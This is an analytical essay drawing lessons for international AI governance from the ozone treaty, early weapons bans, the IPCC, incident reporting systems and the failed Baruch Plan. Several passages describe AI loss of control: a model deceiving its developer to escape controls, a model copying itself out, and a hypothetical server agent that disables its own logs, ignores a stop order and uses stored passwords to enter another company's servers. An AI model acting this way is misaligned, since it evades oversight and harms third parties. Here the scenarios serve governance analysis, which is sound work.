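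About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, although the evidence was still weak. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in industrial countries live. Models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. The few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease. The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of three halons, related chemicals found mainly in fire extinguishers.

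Firm attribution came in March 1988, when an international panel reviewed all the earlier measurements and the results of an Antarctic expedition that was under way during the Montreal negotiations. The panel found that ozone had declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs and halons were responsible for the Antarctic losses too. The models behind the treaty had therefore underestimated the losses. David Fahey, a co-chair of the protocol's scientific panel, said in CPR's *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn’t The Political Football* (2017) that governments had only built "a brake pedal" in 1987, which would slow the car without preventing the crash.

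But they had also made the treaty unusually easy to tighten. Expert panels review the science, technology and economics at least every four years. Any country can then propose an adjustment, such as an earlier deadline for a chemical already on the list, and the secretariat circulates it six months before the members meet. If the members try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment. It then binds every member, including those that voted against it, without parliamentary ratification, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

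At first the majority also had to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the chemicals. An amendment published by UNEP replaced that condition with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among all other countries. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that states must ratify.

Governments used the procedure quickly. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in November 1992 industrial countries brought the date forward to 1996. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the Copenhagen adjustments bound all members from September 1993. The list of controlled chemicals has grown from eight to more than ninety.

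### Did a scare or a substitute do the work?

Many accounts credit the discovery of the ozone hole with prompting international action. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the Canadian research institute IISD, says that it spurred governments to agree to the Montreal Protocol. A 2018 United Nations handbook says that the discoveries of the time, including the hole, also prompted the Vienna Convention. This gets the order wrong, since governments adopted the convention before the British paper reporting the hole appeared.

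Benedick says that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the talks, because it did not fit the theory and might have had natural causes. He has some interest in saying so, since the treaty looks more far-sighted if the hole played no part. But governments had set the 1987 target before the hole was public, which supports his account. The hole probably made ministers more willing to sign. Even so, it was a set of readings from a remote research station and had not hurt anyone. A defender of the shock view who counts it as a shock therefore accepts that measurements can prompt institutions to act before anyone is hurt.

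The other objection is that giving up CFCs was easy because substitutes were on the way. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and in 1986 the largest, DuPont, said it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if regulation made them worth buying. A company with a lead in that research might even profit from a ban. However, the substitutes were neither ready nor cheap in 1987, and Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union argued that they did not exist or would cost too much. Most reached the market after the treaty created demand for them. The prospect of substitutes made agreement much easier, but governments still needed a reason to pay for them, which came from the science.

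Some companies also wanted the science settled. Benedick told the American Physical Society in 2001 that the British government, which opposed strong controls, stopped paying for the Antarctic research in 1985. The trade association of American chemical manufacturers took over the funding. It did not want controls either, but its members needed to know what to plan for.

By the three-part test, the ozone case is about the best example of learning on record. Governments endorsed a new belief, adopted binding rules, and tightened them soon after new evidence came in. It is a weaker precedent for AI when it comes to costs, because a refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, while no one can offer a company a safe substitute that does everything its most capable AI system does. Narrower limits, such as a ban on one risky training method when a safer one works nearly as well,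 might be closer to the ozone case.

### Two weapons that states banned early

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon. No state had done so, but there had been something of a scare in July 1962, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific and damaged several satellites. The Cuban missile crisis followed that October, and a year later the UN General Assembly called on states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The objection about substitutes is stronger here than in the ozone case. Missiles on land or in submarines were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control than bombs in orbit, so the superpowers gave up little. The treaty mainly turned their existing restraint into law before either had orbital weapons it would want to keep.

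In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Several countries were working on such weapons, and a Chinese company had offered one for sale, but no army had used them to blind enemy soldiers on a large scale. From 1989 to 1991 the International Committee of the Red Cross had brought together doctors, lawyers and weapons specialists to predict the injuries. Their forecast seems to have influenced governments more than any event did. Armies again had alternatives, though. The protocol lets them use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind people by accident, and soldiers have many other ways to disable an enemy.

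Both bans came early, which is probably why states gave up little by agreeing to them. A state gives up a weapon more readily before it has paid for a programme and recruited people whose careers depend on it. This suggests that limits on AI should start with dangerous capabilities that no company yet sells, since limits on products with a billion users will be much harder to agree.

### Designing a body to assess the evidence

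The ozone talks also led to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the institution that most proposals for AI copy. In the 1980s a small and largely self-selected group of scientists assessed climate change for two UN agencies. In the summer of 1987 Benedick recommended a formal body under governments, because he thought findings from a larger and more varied group would be more credible. Some officials in the Reagan administration who usually opposed environmental rules supported the idea because they hoped to gain more control over the science, which environmental groups feared would happen. Benedick expected the scientists to win over the governments, and he believes they did. The IPCC began work in 1988.

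Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the same tension in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026. Governments trust a panel that represents them and answers their questions, while scientists trust one that can publish findings governments dislike. Too much government involvement damages a panel's credibility, but with too little, nobody uses its findings.

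AI now has two bodies of this kind. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at their first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations backed it. The UN's scientific panel came later and answers to many more countries.

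| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Governments nominate them and an elected bureau selects | The chair recruits the writers, and governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them in a personal capacity |
| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, they approve the summary line by line | No, but their nominees comment on drafts | No |
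| How often it reports | A full cycle takes six or seven years | About once a year | Once a year, with shorter briefs in between |
| May it prescribe policy? | No | No | No |
| Subject | Climate change | General-purpose AI and its risks | AI outside the military |

The choice of experts was contentious at the UN. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have more say over nominations and some link to the panel's administration, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone wanted to limit the involvement of big technology companies, yet four of the forty members work mainly for large American ones. Companies have the best information about frontier systems, so including their staff makes the panel better informed but creates a conflict of interest that it has to manage.

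The climate panel can work with experts nominated by governments partly because climate science is a large and settled discipline. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper, notes that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI had nothing comparable at the time. If governments choose the experts in a young field, political disagreements can more easily be mistaken for scientific ones.

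Approval by governments is slow, and it has become harder at the IPCC as climate change has become more politicised. But critics tend to overlook that a government that has agreed to a summary line by line can't easily dispute it at the next negotiation. In the three-part test for institutional learning, beliefs count as an institution's own only when its members have endorsed them. An approved IPCC summary meets that condition on the day it comes out. The UN's AI panel is independent, which protects what it writes, but its findings don't meet the condition until governments adopt them in a resolution or an agreed statement.

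Speed matters more for AI than for the climate. In December 2019, the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs. A seven-year assessment on the IPCC's timetable would have started with that system and ended in December 2026 with models that do research. Annual reports are the obvious answer, but they leave less time for outside review, and the UN panel's short briefs receive even less scrutiny. The General Assembly also did not specify how the panel would decide its rules of procedure. Oweke says governments could not agree on more detail. At the climate and biodiversity panels, by contrast, all member states meet to decide such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

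The military exclusion removes some of the most dangerous uses of AI from the panel's work, such as nuclear command and autonomous weapons. Military and civilian AI are also hard to separate, since a model that finds flaws in software can help both a hospital and an army. But states would probably not have agreed to the panel without the exclusion.

None of these bodies may tell governments what to do, but the example of the ozone panels suggests that their limited effect has another cause. The ozone panels also leave decisions to governments, but they study the consequences of alternative controls and report to members who can tighten a treaty at their next meeting. The UN's AI panel reports to a discussion forum with no treaty to tighten. It would benefit less from the right to make recommendations than from an existing rule, even a weak one, that governments had promised to review in light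 of its findings.

Another limit of the International AI Safety Report is that it can only summarise research that others have done, as Wallsten points out while calling it a genuine achievement. The 2026 edition records that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but it can't establish whether the frameworks reduce risk, because hardly anyone has studied the question. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI capabilities advance faster than the evidence about their risks.

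### Proposals for AI in this tradition

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) made an early, detailed case for a Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on the climate and ozone panels. The commission would build agreement among experts before the risks materialised, so that governments could act on it. The paper also proposed a body to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to widen access to AI, and a joint laboratory for safety research.

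According to the paper, a commission with broad political membership might fail to reach scientific consensus, and AI might move so fast that looser, less official panels would work better. Governments have since tried both approaches. The International AI Safety Report is close to the looser one, and the UN panel has the broad membership that raised the concern about consensus.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) relies less on consensus than on small steps that prepare for larger ones. A company would first tell its government about a very large training run. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need permission. Auditors would check how companies use their data centres, and regulators could hold back a model that failed independent tests. Internationally, the national AI safety institutes would test models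 together, and the summits would develop common safeguards. An International AI Agency would then monitor compliance and try out inspections. Only countries with a certified system of regulation could import the most advanced chips. Belfield expects this to take years or decades.

The plan assumes that frontier systems need enormous computing power, and Belfield concedes that better algorithms would weaken the case. Regulators had settled on 10^26 operations in training as the point where extra scrutiny begins. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a fixed threshold would soon miss systems as capable as the ones it was meant to cover. An adjustment procedure like the ozone treaty's would help, since members could lower the threshold at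 a meeting without negotiating a new agreement.

Belfield also expects the first structures to create pressure for stronger ones. So far, some have instead been scaled back. Wallsten recounts that the US government revoked the executive order that required companies to report large training runs, and in June 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute and changed its mission. Britain had renamed its institute that February and narrowed its scope. The early ozone measures were more durable because they were in a treaty, which one new administration could not rewrite alone.

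Wallsten thinks that governments lack the concepts they would need to write good rules. He proposes an independent institute of about fourteen scholars, with a budget of some $12 million a year, to develop them. His model is the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Over about fifteen years, RAND and researchers around it developed much of the early thinking about nuclear strategy, including deterrence and second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack). Adler traced the spread of such ideas to Moscow. The institute would study how companies and states compete, test whether safety frameworks change what companies do, and establish agreed facts after incidents. It would not need access to any company's models.

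Wallsten acknowledges that RAND's analysts assumed people behave rationally, which contributed to disastrous misjudgements in Vietnam, and that much of their theory fitted a contest between two players. AI involves many more states and companies, and their capabilities are harder to observe. Nobody can know whether the same ideas would have emerged without RAND.

Ten years is also a long time in AI. Wallsten cites the economist Steven Callander, who describes the regulation of a new industry as a race in which policymakers try to learn enough to act before the industry gains the political power to shape the rules in its favour. If Callander is right, an institute that takes a decade to develop its main ideas could finish after AI companies have become too powerful for governments to act on those ideas.

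## The view that preparation decides what a warning teaches

Governments could act fairly quickly on both SARS and the ozone hole because specialists had already done much of the slow work. Some AI policy researchers therefore think the size of a warning matters less than what institutions have ready when it arrives. Officials can learn a good deal from a small failure if they already have a shared name for what happened, a way to hear about it and a draft rule, but without these they may learn little even from a disaster.

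### Four warnings and five conditions

In AI policy, a "warning shot" is an event that makes an extreme future risk seem real without itself being a global catastrophe. Common examples from other fields are the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, the ozone hole, and COVID-19. Comparing them suggests that a warning is more likely to lead to an international agreement when a trusted body with technical experts already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align, and a workable solution is available.

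| Warning | Existing body | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned interests | Available solution | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mainly domestic | No treaty |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions within five months |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not until 1988 | Predicted, not yet observed | Partly | Partly | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
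| COVID-19 | Yes | Origin disputed | Yes | No | Vaccines, but no treaty text | Pandemic Agreement, not yet in force |

Chernobyl fits this view best. The IAEA had guidelines to draw on, and the Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to join a new forum during the Cold War. After Three Mile Island, other governments sent observers and collected reports, but American regulators could fix the faults at home.

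The ozone case fits this view less well than its admirers suggest. Governments signed the protocol before the cause was firmly established and before substitutes were on the market, so a treaty does not need all five conditions. COVID-19 shows that an existing body is not enough. The 2011 Fukushima accident is also hard to fit to this view. It had the same top rating as Chernobyl on the nuclear event scale, and the same agency was in place, but it produced only a non-binding action plan, possibly because the main conventions already existed.

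The five conditions are best treated as a hypothesis. The four cases are famous and well documented, and a fairer test would include warnings that were forgotten because nothing followed. Five conditions can also combine in 32 ways, so four cases can't show which conditions matter. Knowing that governments signed a treaty also makes it easy to conclude that their interests were aligned.

Wilkinson and colleagues arrive at a similar list from their three crises. That is some support, though COVID-19 appears in both comparisons.

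If the list is roughly right, preparation can supply the body and the solution and make causes easier to establish. It can't change whether harm crosses a border, and it probably does little to align interests.

### The parts of a prepared system

A prepared system starts with a common definition, because officials can't compare incidents until they agree on what counts as one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that they don't yet agree. The public AI Incident Database includes events in which AI nearly caused harm. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, and so does the EU's AI Act for the "serious incidents" that companies must report. California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require harm. The theft of a model's weights, for instance, counts only if someone dies or is injured. The fourth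 kind, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted California's definition.

Criteria that require harm are a mistake for the most dangerous events, since a developer whose weights are stolen will seldom find out what the thieves did with them. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose that three events should call for international coordination even if no one has been harmed yet: an AI system helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, model weights leak, or a developer loses control of a system. For other incidents, assessors would ask how severe the harm is on a five-level scale, whether it crosses borders and whether it is reversible. They would then escalate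 the incident, alert other countries or discard it.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. One of the five involved sexualised deepfakes that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. No single image was severe enough to escalate, so the assessors had to group them. Even as a group, the images did not reach level four harm in any one category, which the rules require, so the assessors seem to have relied partly on judgement. Among the discarded cases was an allegation that OpenAI had flagged a user's violent conversations but did not alert the authorities before the user carried out a school shooting. The criteria exclude it because AI did not cause the attack. That seems wrong, because a reporting system should cover failures to report.

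The next part is a duty to report and a channel for doing so. The AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days after a death, and fifteen days otherwise. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such duties are rare elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 entries on reporting serious incidents, and 78 of them record that no rule exists. Some of the other 27 describe measures that only recommend reporting.

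Outsiders also need access to the channel. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents. Authorities then have to use the reports they receive. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) contains a checklist for grading countries, which sensibly includes both a law and official records since 2024 of how authorities handled particular incidents. An international system also needs to require the authority that receives a report to tell its counterparts abroad.

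People will use the channel more readily if reporting does not harm them. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see most hazards before anyone else does and have the least incentive to report them. According to *The AI Safety community*, a page on the forum LessWrong, a company might report a warning shot to look responsible, but the bad publicity would probably outweigh this benefit. International rules require aviation investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. AI companies would probably need a similar assurance for prompt reports, and their employees would need protection from dismissal. Governments need some protection too, because they can lose trade, as India did after the plague outbreak of 1994.

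Someone other than the developer then has to find out what went wrong. The investigator needs to know what users asked for, what the system did, which permissions it had and who approved recent changes. Most of this is in the developer's logs, so the investigator needs a legal right to see them and a rule that stops the developer from deleting them. Without an investigator whom both sides trust, the cause of a serious AI incident could remain in dispute, as the origin of COVID-19 has.

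A trigger is a finding or event that governments agree in advance will require a set response. Bank regulators have used triggers since the financial crisis. They score the largest banks, and a bank above a certain score automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. The EU's rules on computer failures in finance use thresholds that a firm can check, such as whether a failure affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts longer than a day. By contrast, a developer cannot tell from its data whether an incident falls under the AI Act's category of infringing fundamental rights.

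Some harms have no starting date. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trigger set at any harm at all would always be active. Gomez and colleagues suggest reacting to an unusual rise in harm instead, as banks do with fraud losses.

Draft texts give governments something to adopt when a triggering event occurs. Wilkinson and colleagues think a draft should settle its scope and main duties in advance, leave the details adjustable, and rely on existing enforcement bodies. Some of this preparation doesn't require a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

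The last part of preparation is practice. Japan's finance minister said in October 2026 that the G7 countries intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks in finance, but officials had set no date (EconoTimes, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2026). Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that month that AI companies had been working through their own scenarios for the day after a major incident, including a public revolt. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, recommends a cheaper exercise: making insurers price the most severe AI risks, as the US government already makes them do for hypothetical terrorist attacks.

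### Two plans for when prevention fails

Leading AI companies have published policies that promise stronger safeguards or a delay if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, objects that these promises mostly concern what one company will do to prevent harm, so a power company, a cloud provider or a government can't learn from them what the others will do if prevention fails. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but can't improve itself further. No policy makes clear how dangerous that is or who should act.

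Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. An independent panel would write scenarios. For each scenario, companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Organisations that filed good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts, and they could forfeit a bond if they failed to act as promised.

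The evidence for this is mostly analogy with nuclear safety, public health and critical infrastructure. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avert a disaster, and stop cooperating when they don't know how much is needed. These experiments support the registry only in part, because it would show the players what the others intend to do but not where the danger begins.

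In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) start from what governments would need to be able to do. Britain's official list of risks put pandemic influenza at the top from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that people spread before they have symptoms. So the researchers collected 28 deliberately varied AI disaster scenarios, rather than ranking disasters by likelihood. The scenarios cover loss of control, seizures of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. For each one, they asked which government capabilities it would require, whether a competent government could improvise them in time, and whether anything else could replace them.

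Their pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, and team members rated each one themselves, at most twice. They judged that governments could not usually improvise 12 of the 13 in time, and some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 at once. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priorities a government might choose. The team rightly treats this ranking as tentative. Regardless of the ratings, reporting laws assume that whoever receives a report can trace the cause, contain the system and repair the damage, and nobody has checked whether the recipients can.

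### An incident in two countries

Suppose Canada and Brazil both belong to a system with all of these parts. A Canadian developer sells an AI agent that maintains servers. One night the agent switches off logging of its own activity in the developer's data centre, ignores an order to stop, and uses stored passwords to enter the servers of a Brazilian payments company. Card payments across Brazil fail for six hours, but nobody is hurt.

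| Time | Who hears | What they have to decide | What happens if a step is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a day | The developer tells the payments company and the Canadian authority, which tells the Brazilian one | Whether to suspend the agent for every customer | If the definition requires serious harm, nobody has to report. Without protection, the engineer who noticed may wait for a lawyer. |
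| Within a week | Independent investigators send first findings to both governments and to other developers | Whether similar agents have the same fault and should stop running | Without an investigator or preserved logs, the developer blames hackers, Brazil blames the developer, and rival companies learn nothing |
| Within a month | All member governments receive the full findings | Whether to adopt a draft rule that no agent may control its own logs | Without a trigger, nobody has to meet. Without a draft, the members meet and appoint a working group. |

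Suppose the investigators find no hackers. Instead, they find that the agent, which had been rewarded in training for clearing alerts, switched off the logs that produced them. They also find that two rival products were trained the same way. Because the fault is shared and the incident reached two countries, the trigger requires the members to meet. The two authorities already know from earlier exercises whom to call at night.

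Under the definitions now in force, a case like this could end on the first day without being reported. Six hours of failed payments are probably not an "irreversible" disruption under the AI Act. California's clause on loss of control requires death or injury, so a report there would depend on whether switching off the logs counted as deception that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The Brazilian company might record only an outage, and the Canadian developer might record only a bug.

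The first week of the example is crisis response. By the three-part test, institutional learning happens only at the meeting, if the members endorse the findings and adopt the rule because of them. Learning would be easier to prove here than in most historical cases, since the findings would be dated and the members would have had to say what they thought of the findings.

### How preparation could fail

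Governments can set triggers too high. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that a cyberattack that left 10,000 people with documented psychological harm would not meet it. Companies can also game a threshold by treating many linked failures as separate small ones, and California's law has no provision for adding them up. But if governments set triggers too low, false alarms will lead officials to ignore later alarms.

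The EU's financial rules address the splitting of incidents by making firms combine failures that share a cause. The height of a trigger matters less if it requires only a small response. A trigger that only obliges governments to meet can be set low, because a false alarm takes up an afternoon. One that shuts down a product has to be set higher, and companies will contest it more strongly.

Secrecy is a harder problem. The findings on the Canadian agent would help rivals copy the product and criminals evade logging elsewhere. Mengesha suggests giving different recipients different levels of detail, or delaying publication. Every government could then receive the warning and the remedy, while only a few investigators saw the method. This would work among allies, but a government that distrusts the investigators has little reason to accept a conclusion it can't check. Mengesha considers global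 coordination unrealistic for now and would begin within countries or between close partners such as the United States and Britain. That is probably the only practical way to start, though it leaves out China, whose response to a serious incident could matter as much as America's.

A plan may also change nothing because nobody has the authority to carry it out. WHO had regulations, an expert committee and a procedure for declaring emergencies, and it used them in January 2020. Governments then chose their own responses, from largely voluntary measures in Sweden to mass quarantine in China. Mengesha accepts that companies might file impressive plans they don't intend to follow, but argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions need practice. That seems right as long as officials test the plans. If they take a full registry as proof that they are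 ready, it could leave them worse off.

The capability pilot gives a rough idea of how much authority matters. Mobilising institutions was useful in many scenarios but changed the outcome decisively in only 4 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for containing an AI system already in use. Few people did the rating, but it is plausible that coordination seldom ends a crisis unless someone can also stop the system. A government can give itself that power over companies at home. For companies abroad, it needs another government's cooperation, and a good plan does not give that government a reason to cooperate.

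## The view that interests, not ignorance, block new rules

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and rivalry between states, think that when states fail to cooperate, it is usually only because they lack a reason to. In their view, governments often understand a danger well enough but disagree about who should give something up, and another scientific panel or a better-drafted treaty can't settle that disagreement. Realists argue that international rules change when power shifts or when a strong state finds an advantage in changing them. Officials then describe the change as a lesson, but on this account learning doesn't explain why it happened.

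### Why realists distrust learning

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions have little effect of their own on what states do, because the strongest states shape them to serve their own power. No higher authority protects states from one another, so each worries about its rivals' gains from a deal as well as its own. A rule that makes two countries safer can still fail if it leaves one weaker relative to the other.

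Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) challenges theories of shared knowledge more directly. In radio, one of his subjects, engineers can tell two countries that their stations will interfere with each other unless they divide the frequencies, but not which country should get the better ones. Krasner thought relative power mostly decided such questions. More research would not help, because neither country is mistaken about the facts.

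If this view is right, the states leading in AI will accept rules that barely constrain them, such as hotlines, broad principles and promises to do what they would have done anyway. They will also accept rules that constrain a rival more than themselves. A freeze on training larger models, for example, would suit whichever country was ahead when it began. They will refuse inspections of their best laboratories and any body that can outvote them. Countries without frontier companies will ask for limits on the leaders and a share of the technology. A frightening test result will not change these positions unless it changes who stands to gain. Wilkinson and colleagues explain the present deadlock in much the same way, but they think a crisis could break it.

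### The Baruch Plan

The failure to control the atomic bomb in 1946 is the best historical support for this view. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed more than 100,000 people. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted its first resolution, which created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons under effective safeguards. The commission consisted of the Security Council's eleven members and Canada.

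The American proposal began with a group of officials and scientists that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. They thought inspections alone would fail, because the same uranium and many of the same plants could supply either power stations or bombs. They wanted an international authority to control the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Any enrichment plant run by a national government would then be proof of cheating. If a government seized the authority's plants on its territory, other countries would have perhaps a year's warning before that government could build bombs.

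President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal, and Baruch toughened it by calling for swift punishment of violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The campaign group ControlAI's essay *Cold War to Code War* (2024) points out that the plan also entailed the complete nuclear disarmament of the United States. The dispute was mainly about when that would happen. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, with disarmament before controls.

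| | American plan, 14 June 1946 | Soviet proposal, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Create the international authority and its controls | Ban the production and use of atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up once the controls work | Every state destroys its stock within three months of the ban taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | The authority runs them | National governments keep them |
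| Violations | The Security Council punishes them, without a veto | States punish them under their own laws, and the veto stays |

Either order left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign surveyors and given up its bomb project while the United States kept its weapons, with no fixed date for surrendering them. Even after disarming, the Americans would have known how to build a bomb. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its roughly nine bombs and trusted a closed country not to build any. Truman told Baruch in July that America should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm. That month, while the commission was meeting, the US Navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Stalin had made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority the previous August.

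The veto mattered for a similar reason. Most members of the Security Council usually sided with the United States, so without a veto the Soviet government could expect its rivals to decide whether it had cheated and how to punish it.

In September 1946 the commission's scientific and technical committee, which included Soviet and American members, reported unanimously that it knew of no scientific fact that ruled out effective control. This agreement was fairly close to what believers in gradual learning hope an expert panel will achieve, but it made no visible difference to the negotiations.

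Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year, when some of the commission's members would change. On 30 December ten members voted for a report based on his plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor in Moscow five days earlier. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The talks continued until 1948, when the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution endorsing the commission's work. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

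By the three-part test, the members' stated beliefs had changed, since they had all endorsed eliminating atomic weapons, but no binding rule followed. A catastrophe and wide knowledge of the danger were therefore not enough, which counts against the stronger versions of both the shock view and the gradual view. ControlAI attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and suggests that giving it up in arms control is largely symbolic. This underrates the practical loss to the Soviet Union, since Stalin would have given up the only means he could see of ending the American monopoly.

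But the case does not show that knowledge never matters. The plan was about as demanding as an arms agreement can be, and no satellites existed to check compliance from a distance, so its failure is weak evidence about smaller rules. Historians also disagree about how seriously either government wanted a deal. And the two sides shared less knowledge than one might assume after Hiroshima, since nobody had yet lived with two large arsenals aimed at each other. In September 1946 Stalin said publicly that atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but not decide a war. He may have been bluffing, but if he meant it, ignorance was part of the problem.

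### Washington, Beijing and Moscow on who should decide

AI has revived the question of who decides. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). RT's *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), a Russian report of the speech, says that he also committed the United States to diplomacy and said it was already taking its own measures for safe development.

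Part of the American argument is that slowing a useful technology would mean losing some of its benefits. Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global structure, and that the United States wanted its allies to share in the benefits (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). In June, the State Department official Jacob Helberg had urged governments to see AI through "the lens of opportunity" and to rely on partnerships among free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

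The administration also insists that the decision is a national one. President Trump called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme", according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme' as Amodei and Altman head* (Roytburg, 2026). The third reason is competition, which Trump has been more open about than Kratsios. He declared that the country would keep racing to become the undisputed leader, according to *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his refusal to slow down mainly to competition with China.

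Each of these reasons has some merit. A slow international body could delay medicines as well as weapons, and voters can remove a national government that regulates badly. But people in other countries can't vote in American elections, and some failures of American AI systems will hurt them. The argument from competition is the weakest against a treaty, because a treaty would bind the competitor too. It holds only if China would cheat or if the United States wants the lead for its own sake.

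China wants AI to be governed mainly through the United Nations, with a larger voice for developing countries. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same meeting that humans must keep the final decision over military AI, and called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He also said that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, condemned exclusive "small circles", and invited more states to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China had promoted.

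Russia's position is fairly close to the American one. 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that Russia's deputy ambassador said states should decide at the national level how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue must be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. A consensus rule would give every participant the kind of veto that Baruch tried to remove.

These positions would not surprise a realist. The leading country rejects outside control. China, which American export controls deprive of the best chips, defends free choice of technology and prefers a forum where developing countries have most of the votes. Fu also promoted open-source models, which Chinese companies release. By Xinhua's account, he proposed no limit on AI systems' capabilities, so China has so far given up very little by supporting global governance.

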